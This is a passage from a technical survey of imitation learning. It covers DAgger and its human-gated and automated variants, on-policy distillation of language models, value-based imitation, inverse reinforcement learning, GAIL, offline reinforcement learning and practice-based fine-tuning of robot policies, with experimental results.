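where γ_N goes to 0 as the number of rounds N grows. On average, its choices then do almost as well as the best single policy picked afterwards. (This "regret" compares losses over training rounds and is not the lost reward of the earlier sections.)

Training on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl around a single lowest point. After 50 rounds, another round adds only 2% to the data, so the next policy is nearly the same as the current one. The next policy has trained on the states the current one reached, so the current one must do almost as well in those states.

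The left side of the inequality is the average loss of the policies on *their own* states, which cloning cannot measure. At least one policy must do as well as the average. So if the best single policy is wrong in a fraction ε_N of all collected states, at least one of the N policies is wrong in at most ε_N + γ_N of the states it reaches itself. For example, if ε_N is 2% and γ_N is 1%, that policy is wrong in at most 3% of its own states. Its extra cost over a run is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N), where u is the cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over.

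The theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which would be hundreds or thousands for many tasks. It also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. In practice, it matters more that ε_N is small, which means that some policy the model can represent must agree with the expert on all the collected states. More rounds cannot make up for a model that is too weak to do this.

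### A kart and Super Mario

The kart demonstration that Bagnell described comes from this paper. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and a linear controller steers it five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. In each round, a person supplied about 1,000 answers, enough for one lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an older interactive method that picks at random among the policies from all rounds, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. At five answers a second, 15 laps take 50 minutes of a person's time.

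The second game was Super Mario Bros., in which the learner chose which combination of four buttons to press. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw a coarse grid around Mario. The score was the distance Mario covered before dying or running out of time, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger averaged 2,980, or 3,030 when the expert's share of the decisions halved every round. The clone scored much lower and stopped improving as the number of recordings grew.

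Mario often got stuck against an obstacle when controlled by a policy trained only on the planner's recordings. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings had no examples of getting over one from right beside it. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner's answers in those states were added to the training data, and later policies learned to jump. DAgger used 5,000 answers per round for 20 rounds. A program can easily give 100,000 answers, but a person answering five times a second would need about five and a half hours.

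### Who controls the machine

In the original DAgger loop, a human expert turns a steering wheel that is not connected to the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people need to feel the effect of their actions to steer well. If control passes back and forth at random, the driver feels this as a lag and may overcorrect, as pilots do when an aircraft responds late. In the paper's driving simulator, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner did more of the driving. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's answers had got worse.

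In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until the human sees it getting into danger. The human then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the human's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Every method started from the same 10,000 recorded actions and collected up to 10,000 more in five rounds. In about a kilometre of test driving, the clone left the road six times and hit one simulated car. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one car, while HG-DAgger's did neither. The clone's six departures are probably more than bad luck, but a kilometre is far too short to show which of the two interactive methods is safer, and Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into the figures.

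The interventions also provided a way to set an alarm threshold. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks, logged how much they disagreed whenever the human took over, and used the average of the last quarter of these values as the threshold. The learner had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from difficult positions where disagreement was below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started from similar positions where disagreement was above it. A team that already trains several models to look for gaps in its data can use interventions to set this threshold instead of guessing it.

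Human gating requires someone to watch all the time. SafeDAgger, introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), automates the decision of when the expert takes over. It trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert drives, and only those states go into the training data. In a racing simulator with a rule-based driver as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger and produced a policy that drove more laps without a crash.

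A large difference between two actions can be harmless, though, while a small one can matter in a critical state. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore hands control to the human in two kinds of state. In *novel* states, several copies of the policy propose very different actions. In *risky* states, a separate network estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish the task, even if the state is familiar. The user sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that about that share of the states seen so far exceeds each one. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated risk is low.

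Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All of them started with 30 demonstrations. The clone also received about as many extra demonstrated actions as the human supplied to the other methods. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that leaves the human in control for longer.

| | Interventions per training run | Human actions per training run | Success alone | Success with human help |
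| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

SafeDAgger did no better than cloning here, although it interrupted the human most often. Asking the expert is not enough if the questions come at the wrong moments. ThriftyDAgger did best, but it collected about twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced its success without human help to 49 of 100.

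Which method burdens the human least depends on how long each switch takes. Hoque and colleagues measure this burden as the number of interventions times the sum of the switching time and the length of an intervention. With the table's figures, ThriftyDAgger has a lower burden than HG-DAgger only if each switch takes longer than about 38 of the robot's steps. This measure leaves out the time the human spends watching, which is the whole run with HG-DAgger.

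When one person supervises several robots, watching them becomes the main burden. In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants reported more frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger, probably because HG-DAgger required them to watch three robots at once and SafeDAgger interrupted them often. With one robot and an attentive operator, HG-DAgger is the simpler choice because it needs no risk model or thresholds.

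### When the answers are poor

DAgger's theory assumes an expert who always gives the right action. Zhang and Cho point out that constant labelling soon exhausts a human operator. Even a rested operator can be inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act partly from memory and may respond differently to the same state on two occasions.

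Asking the expert for more corrections can't solve the problem if the learner doesn't see what those corrections depend on. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of HG-DAgger on their furniture assembly task, adding 40 corrections per round. The policy saw only two camera frames, while the scripted expert paused and followed hidden plans. The corrections fixed missed insertions and screwing errors, but the robot still idled and repeatedly aligned a table leg without inserting it, because the corrections contained the same pauses and repeated movements as the original demonstrations. The remedy in such a case is to give the policy a longer history before collecting more corrections.

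Late interventions leave a different gap in the data. If a driver needs a second to notice a problem, HG-DAgger records the way back from the verge but not the small correction that would have kept the car away from it. The learner may get good at recovering but keep making the original mistake. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where a human cannot quickly recognise danger and respond. A simulator can be rewound, so Zeng and colleagues reviewed each failed run, marked the moment when the expert should have stepped in, reset the simulation to that moment and recorded the correction from there.

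In some states the expert has no good answer. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a road beside a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert can only answer "straight on", which is very easy to copy. Suppose policy A stays on the road and disagrees with the expert harmlessly at 3 of 100 steps. Policy B drives over the edge at step 10 and agrees with the expert at every other step. DAgger counts three errors for A and one for B, so it ranks B above A.

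AggreVaTe replaces the count of disagreements with the cost of their consequences. The learner acts until a random moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over until the end of the run. The total cost from that moment on becomes the label for the action. Going over the edge at step 10 of 100 now has a cost of about 90 steps, so A is clearly better. However, each run yields one label instead of one per step, and someone has to be able to measure the cost. Dangerous tasks also need a simulator, because the learner can't safely try out actions near a real cliff.

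AggreVaTe can still mislead a learner that is less skilled than its expert. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short road with a drop on both sides and a longer, safe road. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so the labels favour it. If no policy the learner can represent can stay on the short road, the learner will still take it and fall off, even though it could have managed the longer one.

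### Language models with a teacher

For a small language model, the expert can be a larger one, which does not get tired and can judge every token of an answer in a single pass. In *on-policy distillation*, the small model (the student) writes an answer, and the large model (the teacher) computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The common form of the loss, as Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, write it, is

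$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where x is the problem, y is the student's answer and θ stands for the student's weights. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the token adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the loss. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the token lowers the loss by 0.47. The average over the student's answers is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero only if the two models behave identically on them. Other versions compare the models' probabilities for the likeliest few tokens, or for the entire vocabulary, which gives more information per step but takes more memory.

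As in DAgger, the states come from the student and the judgements from the teacher. The reverse divergence penalises the student for writing something the teacher would not have written, whereas the logarithmic loss used in cloning penalises it for giving a low probability to something the teacher wrote. If the teacher can solve a problem in two ways, a small student can therefore settle on one. But it can't learn a method that it never tries, so developers usually clone the teacher's answers first, a step known as *supervised fine-tuning*.

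Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives figures for both stages. The Qwen team had trained a model on a teacher's answers and then continued training it in two ways.

| | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | Extra computing (GPU hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.0% | 55.6% | none |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
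| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the comparison with an eight-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 problems brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 problems then raised it to 70%. Reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken about two million problems and 9 times as much computing, or 30 times if the teacher still had to write the answers. The exact ratios are uncertain because the two million figure is extrapolated from the trend and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

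A teacher that scores higher than the student is not always a useful expert. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved and distilled its earlier version back into it. The student lost everything it had gained. They then used a seven-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the improved student, and the student fell to the same level. The two teachers preferred nearly the same tokens on the student's own text. Distillation worked when the teacher had learned something new, for example through further reinforcement learning.

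The teacher's way of working also has to be close enough to the student's. Li and colleagues measured the share of the two models' most probable tokens that coincided on the student's text. This share rose from 72% to 91% in successful training but hardly changed in failed training. It takes little effort to measure, so it is a good early check. If it is low, supervised fine-tuning of the student on the teacher's answers beforehand can bring the models closer together.

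Long answers remain a weakness. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's judgements become less reliable further into an answer, and that training becomes unstable at the late tokens first. By then the teacher may be continuing a text it would never have written. Thinking Machines Lab shows a related problem with a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer, which followed from them. This is the cliff problem again, since the teacher no longer penalises what follows the decisive mistake. It does less harm here because the loss still penalises that mistake, but a check of the final answer would also catch the wrong result.

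### When interaction helps

In theory, interaction has no worst-case advantage over cloning if the expert is noise-free and the learner can represent the expert's policy. The large gains in the experiments above have to come from cases outside those conditions. A linear controller that takes 475 pixels as input cannot steer exactly as a person does, and a learner that is given a coarse grid cannot reproduce a planner that reads the game's memory. A noisy expert also falls outside the conditions, and Sriraman and colleagues proved that interaction can then remove an exponential disadvantage.

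Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, identify a further case, in which the learner cannot represent what the expert does but can represent how good each action is. Suppose a driver on an empty two-lane road picks a lane by habit, differently at every bend. To copy the habit, the learner must learn the choice at each bend. But both lanes have the same value everywhere, so the value function is simple.

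Their argument starts from an identity. With Q again standing for the total reward to expect if the expert takes over after one action,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q_t(s,\pi^*)-Q_t(s,\pi)\big],$$

where the states are those the *learner* reaches at step t. The learner doesn't know Q and never sees a reward, but it has a set of candidate value functions that includes the true one. If it does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate, it does nearly as well under the true one.

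Their algorithm, OVI, works through the time steps in order. At each step it runs the policy learned for the earlier steps, collects the states it reaches and asks the expert for an action in each. It then alternates between two updates. The first finds the candidate function that scores the expert's actions highest relative to the learner's. The second makes the actions that this function scores highly more probable. The final policy for that time step is the average over all the updates.

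The number of questions depends on the size of the set of value functions, not on how complicated the expert's policy is. The guarantee is useless for planning how many questions to ask. With 100 steps, a maximum total reward of 1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the basic bound is of order 10¹⁴ questions, and a refined version is still about 10⁸. The guarantee matters because recordings alone cannot give a comparable one.

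| What the learner can represent | Recordings only | Questions in the learner's own states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expert's policy | enough | enough |
| The expert's value function, but not its policy | not enough | enough |
| Only the reward | not enough | not enough |

"Enough" means that the amount of data needn't grow with the number of states. A task with two decisions shows why recordings fail in the middle row. At a fork, both roads are equally good for the expert, who always goes left. A learner that knows only the values has no reason to prefer the left road, so it takes the right-hand one half the time. There it faces a second choice that no recording contains, and it guesses wrong half the time. It therefore fails in a quarter of its runs, however many recordings it has. Asking the expert once on the right-hand road would give it the correct second choice. A clone that copied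 the expert exactly would never take that road, but in a task with many such forks, it would have to learn the expert's arbitrary choice at every one.

Viano and colleagues tested this by shrinking the learner's network. In four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with 2 to 64 units in each. The smallest learner had 4 weights between its hidden layers, compared with the expert's 4,096. Methods that used recordings got ten expert runs, and interactive methods got ten rounds of questions. The researchers repeated everything with 50 random seeds.

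With the full-size network, cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks, but these methods, which don't learn values, got worse as the network shrank. OVI, which both asks the expert questions and learns values, did best overall at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, which learns values from recordings alone, generally got worse faster than OVI, most clearly on the pole task and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up.

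The experiment used a simplified OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. The tasks are small, and nobody has yet shown the same gain for distilling language models. The result does explain why DAgger can disappoint. It still tries to match the expert's actions, so it needs a policy that agrees with the expert in the states the learner reaches. The linear kart controller could agree closely enough, but a network with two units per layer couldn't.

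OVI also gives up the similarity to the expert that DAgger keeps. In a synthetic task with many equally good policies, OVI matched the expert's reward much sooner than DAgger did, but its runs remained as different from the expert's as they had been at the start. This is fine if only the reward matters, but it is a drawback if other people have to predict what the machine will do, or if the expert's habits protect against dangers that the reward leaves out.

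A team can find out whether interaction is worth the effort for a particular task by repeating Bagnell's comparison on a small scale. It trains one policy with 1,000 additional expert answers from new demonstrations and another with 1,000 expert answers in states its current clone has reached, then compares their rollouts. If the two do equally well, collecting more demonstrations is the easier option.

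## Learning from outcomes instead of copying

DAgger and its relatives treat the expert's action as the right answer. A learner can instead judge an action by what happens afterwards. It can then ignore harmless differences from the expert and sometimes outperform them, but unlike behavioural cloning, it needs a way to evaluate those outcomes.

| Method | Reward | New trials | Model of the dynamics |
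| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | no | no | no |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL | no | yes | no |
| Offline reinforcement learning | yes, recorded with the data | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning after cloning | yes | yes | no |
| Planning | yes, or a goal | no | yes |

The trials can take place in a simulator if it is accurate enough.

### Working out the reward from demonstrations

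*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. In the classic version, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen. For a delivery robot, these might be its speed, its distance from the nearest person and the energy it uses. The weights w are unknown. If F(π) is the list of expected feature totals over a run under policy π, the total reward is w·F(π), so

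$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=w\cdot\big(F(\pi^*)-F(\pi)\big)\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|F(\pi^*)-F(\pi)\| .$$

If the reward weights w have length at most 1, a policy whose feature totals are within ε of the expert's earns at most ε less reward than the expert, whatever the true weights are. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses this to explain why *apprenticeship learning* only tries to match the feature totals and doesn't need the true reward. Demonstrations never determine the reward uniquely, because a reward of 0 for everything makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) resolves this ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, which favours behaviour that is as random as the matched features allow.

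Newer methods turn the search into a game. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, write it as

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\;J(\pi^*,r)-J(\pi,r),$$

where J(π, r) is the total reward of policy π under reward r. One side picks the reward under which the expert beats the learner by the most. The other side improves the learner against that reward, using ordinary reinforcement learning. If no candidate reward separates the two by much, the learner is nearly as good as the expert under the true reward too, provided that the true reward is among the candidates. The learner acts in the environment during every round, so the comparison covers the states that it reaches itself.

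*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a classifier in place of a list of rewards. The classifier D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the policy rather than the expert. Training alternates between updating the policy to minimise log D and updating the classifier on the policy's new runs.

In the lane-keeping example, the human was near the edge in 0.1% of frames and the clone in 20%. Suppose the classifier uses only the car's position and is trained on equally many frames from each driver. Its best estimate of the probability that an edge frame came from the clone is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.001), or 99.5%. The cost is the natural log of that probability, about −0.005. For a central frame, the probability is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.999), or 44%, and the cost is −0.81. The policy therefore lowers its cost by staying in the middle, although nobody specified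 that the edge is bad. Cloning lacks this signal because its training data never include the clone's own visits to the edge.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using about 50 state-action pairs from each expert run. On Humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. On four other walking and running robots, cloning did reasonably well once it had enough demonstrations. On Reacher, a simple arm that moves its tip to a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

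GAIL needed fewer demonstrations than cloning, but about as many steps in the environment as were used to train the experts from the true reward. It learns which actions bring it closer to the expert's behaviour by trying random variations, so a real robot would have many of the accidents of ordinary reinforcement learning. Where those accidents would be serious and there is no good simulator, cloning is the better choice. A poor set of candidate rewards can also make this kind of imitation worse than cloning. On the four-legged Ant, two older methods that allowed only rewards that were weighted sums of given features produced policies that did worse than random actions.

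The case for learning from trials is strongest when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly. It will then make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that only trials can show which of them seriously hurt its performance. They reduce the number of trials by starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations, so the learner doesn't have to find those states by chance. However, a humanoid robot trained this way may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get to that point. To avoid this, they start some practice runs from states that a policy within the learner's abilities could reach, taken from other data such as weaker demonstrations.

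### Joining good parts of different recordings

Offline reinforcement learning needs no new trials, but it does need a record of the rewards. It can solve the delivery problem that cloning could not, in which one driver took 10 minutes for the first leg and 30 for the second, and another took 30 and 10. The method works backwards. The fastest recorded route from the midpoint to the end takes 10 minutes, so taking the first driver's route to the midpoint gives a total of 20 minutes, which no driver achieved. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, call this *stitching* and consider it a defining strength of the approach.

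Two methods that need less computation also use rewards but can miss the 20-minute route. *Filtered cloning* copies only the best runs, and here every run takes 40 minutes. *One-step improvement* estimates how good each action would be if the demonstrators made all later decisions, then shifts the clone towards the better actions. Suppose a direct road takes 25 minutes. Going through the midpoint appears to take 30, because the drivers average 20 minutes on the second leg, so the improved clone takes the direct road and never finds the 20-minute route.

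Working backwards can overestimate the value of actions that nobody recorded, a problem cloning doesn't have. At every state, the method takes the highest estimated value, even if it belongs to an unrecorded action. Suppose 20 unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and a network estimates their values with random errors of typical size 0.1. The highest estimate will be around 0.19. That error then raises the estimated value of the state before, and so on back to the start. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the action and correct the estimate from the result. In offline learning, nothing corrects the estimate until the policy acts.

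*Conservative* methods therefore subtract a penalty b from actions with little data behind them. In the version that Kumar and colleagues analysed, each update is

$$\hat Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a'),$$

where r̂ and P̂ are the rewards and dynamics estimated from the recordings. The penalty shrinks roughly with 1/√n when the data contain n examples of the action. If it were exactly 1/√n, an action that succeeded in 60 of 100 recordings would score 0.5, and one that succeeded in its only recording would score 0.

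### When offline learning beats cloning on the same data

The most detailed comparison dates from 2022. Kumar and colleagues' bound for cloning, given earlier, depends heavily on C\*, which is 1 if the data match the best policy. Their bound for conservative offline learning is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|\,T}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|\,T}{N},$$

up to constants and logarithms, with |S| states, N recorded decisions and total rewards of at most 1. Take 100 steps per run, 1,000 states and ten million decisions. With C\* = 1, the bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline learning. With C\* = 1.01 it is 0.51 for cloning and still 0.11 for offline learning. So the theory favours cloning on perfect data and turns against it after a small departure from perfection.

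They also proved that, on perfect data, no offline method can improve on cloning's rate in the worst case, since every offline method, including cloning, has to guess in states that the recordings don't contain.

Kumar and colleagues show that a form of offline learning can do better than cloning on tasks easier than the worst case, where a run contains only about one critical state and many actions are good enough everywhere else. In an open room, for example, it can learn from the rewards that any of several directions will do, while a clone uses its data to learn the particular direction the expert chose. At the doorway, where the choice of action is critical, the two do equally well. However, the proof assumes that the data contain enough examples of every action in every state. Recordings of an expert who always takes the same action in a given state don't meet that condition, so the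 result explains why rewards can help but doesn't guarantee an advantage on ordinary demonstrations.

Mixed-quality data can meet this requirement more easily. A failed attempt has a reward of 0, so the learner can learn to avoid it, while a clone would copy the failure. Kumar and colleagues give a bound for noisy data that grows with √T, while the clone's bound on expert data grows with T. Their bound depends on a strict condition: the noisy data must contain plenty of examples of everything the best policy does, except what it does very rarely. In one reading of the condition, with 100 steps per run, any state-action pair that accounts for at least one in 10,000 of the best policy's decisions must make up at least 1% of the data, so there can be at most 100 such pairs. The experiments are better evidence than the bound.

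The simplest of these used grids of 10 by 10 squares with walls and lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and nothing after touching lava, and 10% of its moves went in a different direction from the one it chose. One map had a single critical gap in a wall, another had three, and in the third, a cliff walk, every state was critical. Cloning did best when the data came purely from the optimal policy. This is plausible on the cliff, because each state has only one good enough action and the expert's recordings already show it. Offline learning did much better than cloning when the recorded runs started from different squares than the test runs, even though the demonstrator's actions were still optimal. Its lead grew when the researchers mixed random behaviour into the data.

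The next experiments used larger tasks and CQL, a conservative method for offline learning. In the drawer tasks, a simulated arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, in two cases after clearing an obstruction. The noisy data came from a scripted policy that often failed. Each data set had 5,000 runs. The hand tasks used human demonstrations of a simulated 24-joint hand. In the mazes, a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal.

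| Success (%) | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Same, second drawer in the way | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Same, object in the way | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hand opens door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | not reported |
| Hand hammers nail | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | not reported |
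| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | not reported |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not reported |

The gain from noisy data in the drawer tasks is far too large to be chance. The door result goes the other way, but the seven-point difference is within the error for three random seeds. The results for untuned CQL may matter most to a project choosing a method, because without careful tuning, offline learning did worse than cloning on most of these tasks. The comparison was not biased against cloning, since the tuning used no rollouts and Kumar and colleagues reported cloning's best checkpoint.

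However, the cloned policies of 2022 were weaker than today's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book that reviews older benchmark results, reports that cloning alone performs about as well as many popular offline methods if the policy can represent several ways of acting, as diffusion policies can. Offline methods may therefore have done better in older comparisons partly because the cloned policies averaged between good actions instead of choosing one.

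In newer work, the advantage of offline reinforcement learning over cloning still depends on data quality. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) trained policies on data from robots with different bodies. On expert data for walking forwards, cloning scored 63.3 and offline learning 63.4. On a data set that included the behaviour of less skilled policies, cloning scored 49.7 and offline learning 54.6, a much smaller gain than in the drawer tasks.

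A team that has already cloned a policy can get noisy data with little extra work by keeping the clone's test rollouts, marking each as a success or failure, and adding them to the demonstrations. This only works where failed test runs are acceptable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate method can't beat the clone, the recordings may lack the information needed to improve on it, or the method may have overfitted its value estimates.

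### Long tasks are hard for offline learning too

Kumar and colleagues concluded that offline learning has the greatest advantage on long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, suggests that this holds only if the method can keep its value estimates accurate over the whole task. Its datasets contained up to one billion recorded steps for each of four simulated tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. A robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes in one task and solve a button puzzle in two others, and a humanoid had to cross a giant maze in the fourth. The learners had exact state information, and the data was designed to cover the necessary behaviour.

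None of the four standard methods, cloning and three kinds of offline reinforcement learning, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight-cube task. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew, and a network 35 times larger didn't fix this. The recordings showed random behaviour, such as picking up and placing cubes in no particular order, so we can't infer much from cloning's failure about how well it would copy an expert who performs the whole task. Offline reinforcement learning, though, is supposed to be able to exploit this kind of data through stitching.

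Park and colleagues traced part of the problem to the backward calculation. They tested this on a combination lock with up to 4,096 states and two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning updates each value from the estimate for the next step, so an error at the end can pass through thousands of updates before it reaches the start. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total would reach about 41. A version that updates each value from the state 64 steps later covers the same distance in 64 updates, so the total would be 0.64. In the experiment, both versions fitted their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much less accurate, and the errors grew with distance from the end.

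Longer updates also improved results on several of the large tasks. On others, the policy limited performance because the right action depends on a distant goal in a complicated way. On these tasks, it helped to split the policy into two parts, one to choose an intermediate goal and one to work out how to reach it. This helped even with pure cloning, which uses no rewards. SHARSA, the best method overall, combines longer updates with a split policy. A clone proposes several intermediate goals, a value function picks the most promising, and a second clone acts to reach it. SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all.

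Shortening the horizon can discard information that a long task requires. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, a robot might make a detour to fetch a key and use it to open a door 200 steps later. In a 50-step segment around the detour, the detour looks like wasted time. Updates over many steps are also risky because they assume that the recorded behaviour within each segment was nearly optimal.

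For a long task with good demonstrations of the whole job, cloning is therefore still the safer starting point. Offline learning becomes attractive when the good parts are scattered across many recordings, the rewards are reliable and the team can test whether the value estimates are accurate.

### Improving a clone by practice

When the robot can practise, the value estimates can draw on that practice as well as on old recordings. Physical Intelligence did this with π\*0.6, a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and an instruction. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the training method, Recap, in *π\*0.6*. They start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tune it by cloning on the task at hand. Then they repeat three steps.

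1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts an operator also steps in to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The policy trains on all the data again, with each action labelled according to whether it improved the prospects enough. When the robot works, it receives the "positive" label as an input, which asks for the kind of action that helped.

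The label comes from the *advantage*, the difference between how things went and how the second network expected them to go:

$$A=\sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1} r_i+V(o_{t+k})-V(o_t).$$

Here V is the predicted total reward from observation o, and each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the network predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The robot has taken 50 steps to get 80 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +30. If the second prediction is 290 because the shirt has slipped, the advantage is −40. Training is still supervised learning on recorded actions, as in cloning, but bad attempts are useful because the label distinguishes them from good ones. Operator corrections always count as positive.

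The fair baseline is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before practice. Compared with that, Recap more than doubled successes per hour at making a double espresso and folding a button-up shirt, and cut failures by about half. Success rates reached 90% or more on every main task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, the clone already succeeded most of the time, and two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round and reached twice the baseline after the second.

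In a narrower test, Amin and colleagues used learning from outcomes to correct a single fault in a cloned policy. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the baseline to fold it with the collar in the wrong position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy folded it properly 97% of the time.

The clearest advantage of practice over methods that rely on asking an expert is that it can make the robot faster. An operator can show the robot how to rescue a crumpled shirt, but Amin and colleagues point out that interventions are disruptive and can't improve subtle qualities such as overall pace. The learning method also matters. On the same laundry data, two established alternatives, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, struggled to improve on the fine-tuned clone.

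These results come from tasks in which a failure means a badly folded shirt or spilled coffee. *Physical AI* notes that a failed attempt can also damage an object or leave a robot in a state where its plan can't continue. If one attempt in 100 destroys a 20,000-dollar part, 1,000 practice attempts cost about 200,000 dollars in parts, and an imperfect clone may be the better choice. In these experiments, people also had to label the attempts and reset the scene. The robot explored little beyond the variations its policy already produced, so this kind of practice improves a decent clone but is unlikely to lead to a completely new way of doing the task.

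Outcome labels can be wrong. If a rater counts a shirt as folded when it looks tidy from above, practice will make the robot better at making shirts look that way. Behavioural cloning doesn't train the robot towards this error, because it imitates demonstrators who were trying to fold the shirt.

### Testing actions in a model first

Planning moves the trials into a model of the dynamics. At each step, the planner considers many sequences of k actions, predicts where each would lead, and looks for

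$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} r(\hat s_i,a_i)+V(\hat s_{k+1}),\qquad \hat s_{i+1}=\hat f(\hat s_i,a_i),$$

where f̂ is the model and V estimates the reward after the last predicted step. It carries out the first action, observes the real result and plans again. Chess programs do this with exact rules, which is why search improved them so much. The planner can also respond sensibly to a state that no expert ever visited, provided that the model is right there.

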